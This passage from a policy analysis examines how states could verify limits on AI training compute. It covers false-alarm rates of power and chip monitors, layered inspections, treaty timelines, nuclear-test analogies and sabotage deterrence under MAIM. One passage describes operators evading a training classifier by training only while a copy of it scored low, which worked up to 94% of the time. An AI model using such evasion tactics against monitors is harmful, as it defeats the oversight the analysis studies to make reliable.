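If the recordings are independent, the chance that this method ever raises a false alarm at an innocent site is at most 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent operation, it raised three false alarms. But the product keeps shrinking while a site is innocent, so a training run that began after a week of innocent operation would take far longer to detect. Inspectors would probably have to restart the calculation regularly. If they did so every day, each site would have a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, or about one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites.

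The method takes longer to catch a well-disguised run. Against the most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It also can't prevent false alarms from a lawful job that looks like training all day, which would produce one high score after another and could set off the alarm within half an hour. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's false alarms could be correlated in this way for weeks.

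#### From one chip to 100,000

The current-coil monitor that Kimpson tested on a single chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip data centre would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day.

That estimate is extremely uncertain because it rests on one event. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6,900 to 1.5 million false alarms a day. Even 6,900 a day is too many for inspectors to investigate one by one. These figures already account for some protection against brief errors, because the monitor raises an alarm only when three of five windows look abnormal.

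Inspectors could instead count how many chips are in alarm at the same moment. Suppose each false alarm lasts a minute. At 11,000 an hour, about 190 chips would be in alarm at any time, and that number would usually vary by less than 30 by chance. A prohibited run on 1,000 chips would stand out easily. But this works only if the chips' errors are independent. If the operator installed new software on every chip overnight, all 100,000 could be in alarm by morning.

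#### Waiting for a signal that lasts

Inspectors could also require a signal to last for several days. If an innocent site had an independent 3.06% chance of an alarm each day, requiring alarms on three days in a row would cut the expected number of false alarms among 999 innocent sites from 31 to about 0.03. A persistent cause, such as a new chip or a regular batch job, would still produce false alarms.

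Whether inspectors can safely wait three days depends on the size of the site and the compute limit. A run on 1,000 chips takes 29 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit, so a three-day wait uses about a tenth of that time. But a site with 100,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in three days, ten times the limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, that site would reach only a tenth of it in the same time.

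### Where to set the threshold

Inspectors must choose what detector score counts as an alarm, and the score can be misleading when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they built their classifier, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a site is training if the two are equally likely. If only one site in 1,000 is training, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of less than 1%.

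The right threshold depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would cause. A government should respond when the probability of a violation, multiplied by the harm of ignoring it, exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm of responding by mistake. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it should respond when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If it considers a missed violation 100 times worse than a mistaken response, it should respond above about 1%. In the 1,000-site example, where each alarm has a 3% chance of being correct, the government would then respond to all 31 innocent sites that set off alarms as well as to the violator.

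A state that fears a rival could gain a decisive and permanent lead will consider a missed violation extremely harmful, so it will set a low threshold for raising an alarm. That makes sense if the response is a question or an inspection. A mistaken attack would do far more harm, so even a very worried state should have a separate, much higher threshold for using force.

Lowering the threshold also brings less and less benefit. Suppose a lower setting raised detection from 98.9% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 3.06% to 10%. The chance of missing the one violator would fall by one percentage point, but the number of innocent sites flagged would rise from 31 to 100.

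A violator who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the evader had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier. One tactic was to train only while the copy's score stayed below 0.30 and switch to other work otherwise. Such tactics evaded that version up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained the classifier to recognise them.

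This gives inspectors a good reason to keep their software and threshold secret. But the host will want to examine any equipment that inspectors install, and an accused state can't easily challenge an alarm if it doesn't know how the inspectors produced it. None of the proposals described here fully resolves this conflict.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues make the most detailed case for using several methods at once. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. In principle, each layer could check on its own that declared work is what the operator says it is, that known data centres do no other work, and that no large data centre is hidden.

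| Layer | Source of evidence | What could make it fail along with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The host tampers with equipment during or between inspections |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Someone compromises the trusted computers that analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings | The same, since these sensors also need trusted computers |
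| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who decide to report a violation | The violator uses a small and loyal team |
| Interviews | Employees who reveal a violation by mistake | The same |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted signals | The same for informants, but less so for hacking and interception |

The two middle technical layers, taps and sensors, are the least convincing as separate layers because both compare readings with the operator's declaration, and both would probably need trusted computers to rerun some of the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues' study of power use on an A100 shows that, without a rerun, even a perfect power meter could rule out almost no hidden computation. Their method also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. A fault in the computers used for reruns could therefore weaken both layers.

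Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could block prohibited work even at a hidden site, but they acknowledge that this on-chip layer isn't fully independent of other methods either. Inspectors would first have to locate the chip factories and perhaps older data centres, probably with help from satellites and human sources.

The three layers that rely on people depend on a large group being unable to keep a secret. A project with 20 carefully chosen engineers could defeat all three, especially if AI agents do much of the work.

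Shared weaknesses make the six layers less valuable, but still worth having. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If the layers were independent, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. If the taps and sensors always failed together, and the three layers that rely on people always failed together as a separate group, all six would miss it 12.5% of the time.

More layers also bring more false alarms unless the parties agree on how to combine them. Suppose each of six layers had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, detected half of all violations and erred independently. If an alarm from any layer were enough, the system would detect 98% of violations but flag about 170 of the 999 innocent sites. Requiring alarms from at least two layers would reduce the false alarms to about 13 sites and detection to 89%. The assumed rates are invented because nobody has measured, for example,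 how often whistleblowers make false accusations about AI training.

A whistleblower's report is probably one of the best complements to a sensor alarm. An employee might make a false accusation out of anger or for a reward, but neither motive is related to whether a batch job looks like training. The two sources stop being independent if officials respond to an alarm by pressing employees until someone confirms it.

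Baker and colleagues base their assessment on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They say developers haven't yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies, and they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run at the MIRI draft's limit needs only 1,000 chips for 29 days, so even a successful version of their system might miss it.

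### What nobody has measured

Reliably estimating how many alarms would be false requires readings from working data centres where researchers know what every chip is doing. No results of this kind have been published for any of the detectors described here. Kimpson and colleagues tested their site power meter only on simulated data, partly because companies keep site-scale measurements private. They plan a study with real hardware but don't yet have the equipment.

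The laboratory tests also leave out much of what data centres do. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test inference for many users at once, or ordinary data processing. Gargiulo and Kulp ran each job in a continuous loop on one chip. Kimpson's test day included less than half an hour of declared text generation and no service running many models. An agreement might also permit small fine-tuning jobs, which could trigger false alarms from a power meter.

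AI companies could collect much of the missing data, since they have records of what their own chips run. Under the disclosure scheme that Dean and Larsen propose, companies would publish an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Those figures would show how much computing time a company might have misreported, but not how often a detector would wrongly flag a site.

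To show with 95% confidence that a chip monitor averages no more than one false alarm per 100,000 chip-days, a company would need about 300,000 chip-days without an alarm. A data centre with 100,000 chips could provide that in three days, but the trial should last much longer to include more software updates and new chips. Researchers would also need to hide training runs at random times to measure how often the monitor detects them.

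The error rate for whole sites is much harder to measure. For one alarm to be 95% reliable in the 1,000-site example, the test would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 19,000. Demonstrating that would take around 58,000 checks of innocent sites without a false alarm. Inspectors could do this in two months by checking 1,000 sites every day, but only if each day counted as an independent test. Lawful work that causes a false alarm at a site one day will probably cause another the next day.

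## Checking an alarm before acting on it

Nobody knows how often a detector would wrongly flag a whole site, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. Technical proposals often stop at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, don't specify a response. A government would want to recheck its data, question the other side, compare records, interview staff, inspect the site and get a ruling. The training run may finish before these steps are complete.

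### From alarm to finding

Rechecking the data takes hours, or perhaps a day. Analysts look for a broken sensor, a gap in the recording, or a lawful job that has set off the same alarm before. They also check whether other sites raised alarms at the same time, because 200 alarms in one night suggest a software update. If a site's lawful work produces the same readings as training, rechecking won't show which of the two caused the alarm.

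The observer can then ask the host government what the suspect chips were doing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, gives states 48 hours to answer similar questions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them ten days. An answer is useful if it gives inspectors an explanation they can test. For example, if the chips were running a physics simulation, the operator can run it again while inspectors watch the meter. A bare denial is of little use, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

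Asking the host also shows it what the observer can detect and gives a violator time to hide evidence. The 700 gigabytes needed to resume training a 70-billion-parameter model fit on one portable drive, and copying them at a gigabyte per second takes about 12 minutes. Operators would therefore have to keep protected records all the time, before anyone asks for them.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches how inspectors could use such records. AI laboratories and cloud companies would keep them in a form that reveals tampering. A technical secretariat run by both sides would compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring to check whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time. Part of the check is rerunning a sample of that work. Rerunning 1% of a week's work by 1,000 chips would take 100 trusted chips of the same kind about 17 hours, and explaining the mismatches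 might take another two days.

Interviews can reveal who ordered a job and why, which meters can't measure. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors alongside laboratory and data-centre staff so they can question employees and examine hardware. Without inspectors already on site, a round of interviews could easily take a week.

Denials are weak evidence of innocence. Suppose 20 employees know about a secret run and each has a 5% chance of revealing it in an interview. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If inspectors initially put the chance of a violation at 50%, 20 denials should lower their estimate to 26%. If only five employees would know, five denials should lower it only to 44%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is optimistic if security officers have coached them.

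A whistleblower may come forward before any alarm, or never. The UN board lists whistleblower protections among the main verification mechanisms because they let employees credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims. If inspectors respond to a tip by checking only the suspect rack, they may expose their source. They could hide the tip by including that rack in a larger round of apparently random checks, but this would take longer.

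An inspection could establish how many chips are present, how cables connect them and perhaps what is in their memory. Finding the running averages that training keeps for each weight would be strong evidence of training. Access might take days, judging by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then delay access to the site for up to 108 hours. Inspectors get 84 hours inside. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these deadlines remain untested.

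Those rules also let the host cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets. In a data centre, logging off a computer could stop the job inspectors came to see, and cutting the power would erase the chips' memory. An AI agreement would need different rules, perhaps requiring the operator to suspend the job but keep the machines powered on.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the facts amount to a breach. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. If no one has the authority to decide, a dispute can last for years. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Both governments agreed that it existed, but the United States called it an early-warning radar, which a 1972 treaty prohibited at that location, while the Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft. American visitors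 went inside in 1987, but the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989.

The table compares each step with a 29-day training run, the time 1,000 chips take to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The times for asking and inspecting come from the two treaties. The four days for a ruling are the test-ban treaty's deadline for deciding on an inspection request, so a finding of breach would probably take longer. The other times are rough guesses.

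| Step | What it could settle | Time | Share of a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecking the data | Whether a faulty sensor or a familiar lawful job explains the alarm | 1 day | 3% |
| Asking the other side | Whether there is an innocent explanation to test | 2 days | 7% |
| Comparing records | Whether declared work fills the chips' time | 3 days | 10% |
| Interviewing staff | Who ordered the work, and why | 7 days | 24% |
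| Inspecting | What hardware, cables and weights are on site | 8.5 days | 29% |
| Ruling | Whether the facts amount to a breach | 4 days | 14% |

These steps take 25.5 days if done one after another, which is nearly the whole run. If inspectors compare records and interview staff during the inspection, the total falls to 15.5 days. Inspectors who already work at the site could start within hours, which would remove most of another five days.

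Larger sites leave much less time. A site with 100,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so the run could finish before the host has to answer the first question. Daley writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", and calls for monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process.

Suspending the flagged work during the check would also help, but it would leave chips idle. If a chip costs about $31,000, the 2025 price, and lasts five years, idling 1,000 chips for 15.5 days wastes about $265,000 worth of hardware. A state might accept that occasionally, but for 100,000 chips the cost would be $26.5 million, not counting lost customers.

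### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions in another country, but seismologists couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes. Settling the doubtful cases would require on-site inspections. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording.

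Suppose 70 tremors a year were doubtful and one was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 10% chance of reaching the test, and three would have about a 4% chance. With five secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 42% and 20%. Seismologists couldn't determine from their data how much risk was acceptable, and Daley describes both quotas, seven and three, as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

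The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections.

A small annual quota would work even worse for AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, one round of testing flagged 31 innocent sites. Seven inspections would cover fewer than a quarter of those alarms, and the next round might come a day later.

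#### How seismologists got better

Over the following decades, seismologists found that earthquakes and explosions produce different seismic waves for physical reasons. An earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, often over a large area, which produces strong waves along the Earth's surface. An explosion pushes outward briefly from a small point. When the two produce equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves. Locating events more accurately also helped, because an event 50 kilometres underground is too deep to be a bomb.

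More stations made these comparisons possible for smaller events, and other sensors provided independent evidence. The monitoring network for the 1996 treaty includes about 170 seismic stations and detectors for radioactive gases that can escape from an underground test. Confirmation from these gases can take weeks. A station in Japan detected gas consistent with North Korea's February 2013 test about 55 days after the explosion.

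Even a good detector can mislead if its users calibrate it in the wrong place. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. American analysts had based their yield estimates largely on experience in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so explosions there looked larger than they were. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped both calibrate their estimates better.

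Detectors of AI training need the same local calibration. If inspectors calibrated a power meter only at American data centres, they might wrongly accuse a Chinese site that uses different chips and cooling.

#### Where the comparison fails

Seismic waves from an underground nuclear test cross borders, so many countries can check an accusation with their own instruments, but the most informative readings from a data centre stay inside the building. A nuclear test also leaves a cavity and radioactive debris that inspectors can look for weeks later. A training run may leave only files, which the operator can move or delete.

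Data-centre hardware and software change every year, so a reliable sign of training may stop working. Seismic monitoring for nuclear tests is more stable, because the physics of the Earth stays the same and earthquakes don't come to resemble explosions over time. Lawful and prohibited computing can also happen on the same chips in the same week, while a nuclear test has few innocent equivalents.

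The political problem carries over better from nuclear testing to AI compute. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that governments can use real technical doubts to block an agreement. Exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, for example, weakens its seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity unnoticed. Opponents of a compute limit could similarly point to every imaginable way of dividing up a training run, and supporters could reply that each one is impractical.

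### When access exposes secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that arms control is rare because the access each side needs to check the other's compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. In their account, agreement is possible only if each side can safely give the other enough access to satisfy it.

States have reason to worry that even legitimate inspections can be used for spying. In 1999, the American press reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to intercept Iraqi military communications.

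Daley writes that Coe and Vaynman consider the problem worst when permitted and prohibited work share a building and states can't verify an agreement from outside. Missile silos are fairly easy to check because they are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter is much harder to check, since it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable trade secrets. A large AI data centre has some features of both, since its buildings and power supply are visible, but the same chips may be used to serve customers, do research and analyse intelligence.

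Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for secret intelligence work. To rule out a training run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to check those 1,000 chips. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the parties could exempt them, because 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach it. A low limit therefore requires inspections at the sites a government most wants to keep closed. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, which would reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy.

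Daley adds that better analysis can make an agreement harder to reach. Over time, even summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the state could gather computing power for an emergency. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A host that fears this provides less data, so the other side becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access. This makes the host more afraid of spying.

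This reasoning comes from arms-control history, and nobody has observed such a spiral in an AI agreement. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival that warning.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Daley's main technical requirement is "filterability", meaning that inspectors should receive evidence of compliance without also receiving the host's secrets. The host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore sensitive information.

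Sealed facilities for reruns and cryptographic proofs are both attempts to do this. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, presents such techniques as a way for the United States and China to check compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, makes a similar argument from the Chinese side and adds tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

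Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors can choose the questions. Suppose they can ask whether more than a given percentage of a site's chips are busy. By asking first about 50%, then 25% or 75%, and so on, they can find the true figure to within one percentage point in seven questions. The parties would therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

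Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says this doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more hopeful forecast, which does allow for governments using AI for secret work. Filtering also can't stop a state from combining what inspectors learn with what its spies already know.

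### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have announced no limit on training and no inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to a May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, but the United States initially issued no matching statement.

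On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). At a summit later that week, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

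The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

The incident channel is meant for warnings about serious events involving a country's own models. The two governments could also use it to ask about a suspicious data centre, but neither has announced a duty to answer. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the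 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. These centres operate around the clock and exchange messages required by arms-control treaties. They work partly because each government controls its own nuclear weapons and knows what it has done with them. Companies hold most of the facts about AI, and some recent hacking incidents became public only when the companies reported them. If Beijing asked about an American data centre, Washington might first have to ask the operator. A 48-hour deadline would therefore need a domestic law requiring companies to hand over records in less than 48 hours.

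IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, with consultation and review after an incident. The arrangement adapts an existing forum in which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea, and would add technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. This group could examine a disputed alarm, but it would need access to records to resolve it.

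NIPP, an American national-security think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI at all. It argues that arms control was built to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. It also thinks China gains by slowing its rivals while speeding up its own work. If that is right, inspectors should expect Beijing to delay and restrict access, and they could infer little about any particular site from a slow answer.

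*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, takes a more cooperative approach. It examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side can check, and discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Presumably, inspections and interviews would count as oversight, cryptographic evidence as proof, and meters or network taps as infrastructure. The paper treats the three as complementary and says that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

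Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. The test-ban talks are an encouraging but slow example. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks that is too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. In each round, government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it warns.

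## What false alarms do to an agreement enforced by force

If checking an alarm takes longer than the suspected training run, a government has to act on a doubtful signal or let the run finish. A mistaken question or inspection wastes time and some goodwill, but mistaken sabotage harms a state that was keeping the rules. A state that expects such harm has less reason to comply. The problem is worst for MAIM, which relies on sabotage from the start, but it also affects the MIRI draft, which lets the parties disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

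### The threat behind MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They therefore expect great powers to sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far, and they think a government that expects sabotage will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. But a MAIM strike comes before the feared event and is based on a forecast, so the attacker may be wrong about whether there was anything to stop.

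The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert tampering through missile strikes to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a continent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two reasons to start with a mild attack. The target gets a chance to back down, and an attacker who isn't sure the mild attack will work can find out before trying a stronger one.

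In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one activity that would clearly justify an attack, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without people. Much of that work would be inference, so even a perfect detector of training could miss part of it. It would also flag ordinary training unrelated to a recursion.

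Hendrycks and colleagues call on states to learn to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, so that they can spare ordinary consumer services. They also recommend remote locations for data centres and talks about red lines.

### The watched state's choice

Suppose a state is considering a secret training run. Its rival will strike with probability d if it cheats and with probability f if it complies, and a strike of either kind costs it S. On average, cheating is worth the gain from the run minus d × S, while complying costs f × S. The state therefore complies only if:

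- gain from cheating ≤ (d − f) × S

Let S be 100 and d be 0.9. If f is 0.03, the threat deters any project worth up to 87. If f is 0.5, it deters only projects worth up to 40. A government with a project worth 60 would comply in the first case and cheat in the second, even though its chance of getting caught is the same.

Because f applies to the whole country, it can reach 0.5 even when the false-positive rate at each site is low. At the laboratory rate of 3.06%, a country with 22 innocent sites has about an even chance that one round of checks flags at least one of them. With 200 sites, the chance is 99.8%. A rival that struck after every alarm would almost certainly strike the country with 200 sites whether or not it complied, so the threat would give that country almost no reason to comply.

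More sensitive alarms can make this worse. In an earlier example, a lower alarm threshold raised the detection rate d from 98.9% to 99.9% and the false positive rate f from 3.06% to 10%. With S at 100, the largest gain the threat deters falls from 95.8 to 89.9. Lowering the threshold strengthens deterrence only if it raises d more than f.

The watcher could try to make up for false alarms by striking harder. To deter a gain of 40, the strike has to inflict a loss of 46 if the false alarm rate f is 0.03, and 100 if f is 0.5. A state that complies then loses an average of 1.4 in the first case and 50 in the second. A government that expects to lose 50 by obeying an agreement may prefer not to sign it.

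*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a milder threat. Two countries pause AI development, and if one secretly advances and is caught in time, the other resumes development too. In Gan's example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a renewed race is worth 1.0, and an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

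Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true. If a complying country also faces some risk of a false finding, which restarts the race, deterrence requires a higher detection rate. At a risk of 3%, the required rate rises only from 32% to 34%. At a risk of 50%, it rises to 66%, and the pause's advantage over the race halves. Each country would then pay only half as much for monitoring, even though the agreement needs better monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size.

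### The watcher's choice

The watcher has to weigh a strike against waiting. Let C be everything the strike would cost the attacker, including retaliation, and let L be the loss it would avert if the violation is real. Striking pays on average if:

- probability of a violation > C ÷ L

If L is ten times C, the watcher should strike when a violation is more than 10% likely. In the example of 1,000 sites with one violator, a single alarm is right about 3% of the time, so the watcher would wait. If two independent tests both flag a site, the probability of a violation is 51% and the watcher would strike.

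Leaders who fear permanent domination by a rival may consider that loss 100 times worse than the harm from a strike. They would then strike if the probability of a violation were just 1%, so a single alarm would be enough, even though it is probably false. If they consider the loss more than 1,000 times worse, the 0.1% base rate of violations is enough, and they would strike a site that had raised no alarm at all. Better sensors do little to restrain a government that reasons this way, because it would hold back only if it were nearly certain the site was innocent.

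The required probability goes back up because sabotage may not work. If an attack stops a violation only one time in five, it averts a fifth of the loss on average, and a required probability of 1% becomes 5%. *Refining MAIM* notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

If a strike has a 5% chance of provoking a nuclear war, and leaders consider that war as bad as domination, then the expected harm of a strike (C) is at least 5% of the harm from domination (L). A strike is then justified only if the probability of a violation is at least 5%, which rules out a strike after one alarm but not after two that agree.

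*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the same restraint in a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a fixed cost. The smallest prize that would justify the strike is:

- (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize has to be worth about 122 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, but 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. The paper finds no such restraint in a race to artificial general intelligence, because the loser couldn't strike back. But a MAIM strike comes before anyone has won that race, so the United States or China would be attacking a country whose nuclear weapons still work. Fear of retaliation should therefore restrain sabotage more than it restrains racing.

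### Punishment when nobody cheats

The two conditions conflict if deterrence succeeds. If no state ever cheats, every alarm is false, and a watcher that knows this has no reason to strike. But other states have no reason to comply if the watcher never strikes.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), models this problem in cartels. Firms agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price could mean that a rival is secretly selling more or that demand is weak.

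The firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, and after a fixed time they go back to limiting production. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and all the firms know it, yet price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. If the firms forgave low prices, each could sell more than agreed and blame the low price on weak demand.

Members of an AI agreement that relies on imperfect sensors and automatic punishment would sometimes punish one another even if all of them complied. They would therefore want the punishment to be only as harsh as deterrence requires.

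A price war, unlike a missile strike, ends on schedule and needs no special resolve, since a firm whose rivals are flooding the market does best by selling more too. Gan's threat to resume development is similar. In the example, a country that has caught its rival advancing gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting. A government that bombs a data centre has to risk war for the sake of future deterrence, perhaps while privately believing that the alarm was false. It also can't schedule the return to normal, because that depends partly on the other side.

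### Twenty years of monitoring

A small yearly risk of a mistaken strike adds up over a long agreement. At 3% a year, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.97^20, or 54%. If two rivals watch each other and each has a separate 3% yearly risk, that chance falls to 30%. For a 90% chance of no mistaken strike in 20 years, the combined yearly risk can't be more than about 0.5%.

The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In one calibration, the time to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The other side therefore has less and less time to check an alarm.

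MAIM may not need to last for 20 years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect any such deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something they can verify better. If the chance of a mistaken strike is 3% a year, the chance of avoiding one for five years is 86%. But those could be the years when AI improves fastest and governments are most frightened, in which case 3% would be too low.

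### Striking first

Besides worrying about the rival's AI project, the watcher may also worry that the rival is about to attack. Suppose a violation is 3% likely and would bring the watcher a loss of 100, while a strike would bring a loss of 5. The expected loss from waiting is 3, so the watcher waits. Now suppose the watcher thinks its rival might attack it, also for a loss of 100, and that striking first would prevent this. If the chance of attack is above 2%, the expected loss from waiting rises above 5 and striking first looks better, although the evidence about the rival's AI project hasn't changed.

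When one side becomes more likely to strike, the other has more reason to strike first, which in turn raises the first side's risk of being struck. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, calls this a pre-emptive spiral. A false alarm could start one even if the watcher decides not to strike, provided the other side learns how close the watcher came.

Defensive measures can also escalate suspicion. A state that fears sabotage may move its chips underground, restrict visitors and change its network equipment. A violator would take the same steps, so the watcher judges a violation more likely.

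Some decision-makers may not accept the rules of this standoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that regards large training runs as normal business would see sabotage of its data centre as an unprovoked attack, and might respond accordingly.

### Al-Shifa, Iraq and a Chinese ship

No state is publicly known to have attacked a data centre because it mistook inference for training. The closest precedents are attacks on suspected weapons programmes, where the evidence also involved equipment with lawful uses.

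On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The main physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory, in which a laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials also believed that Osama bin Laden had financial ties to the plant, which supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that President Clinton and several senior advisers still defended their judgment, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support it.

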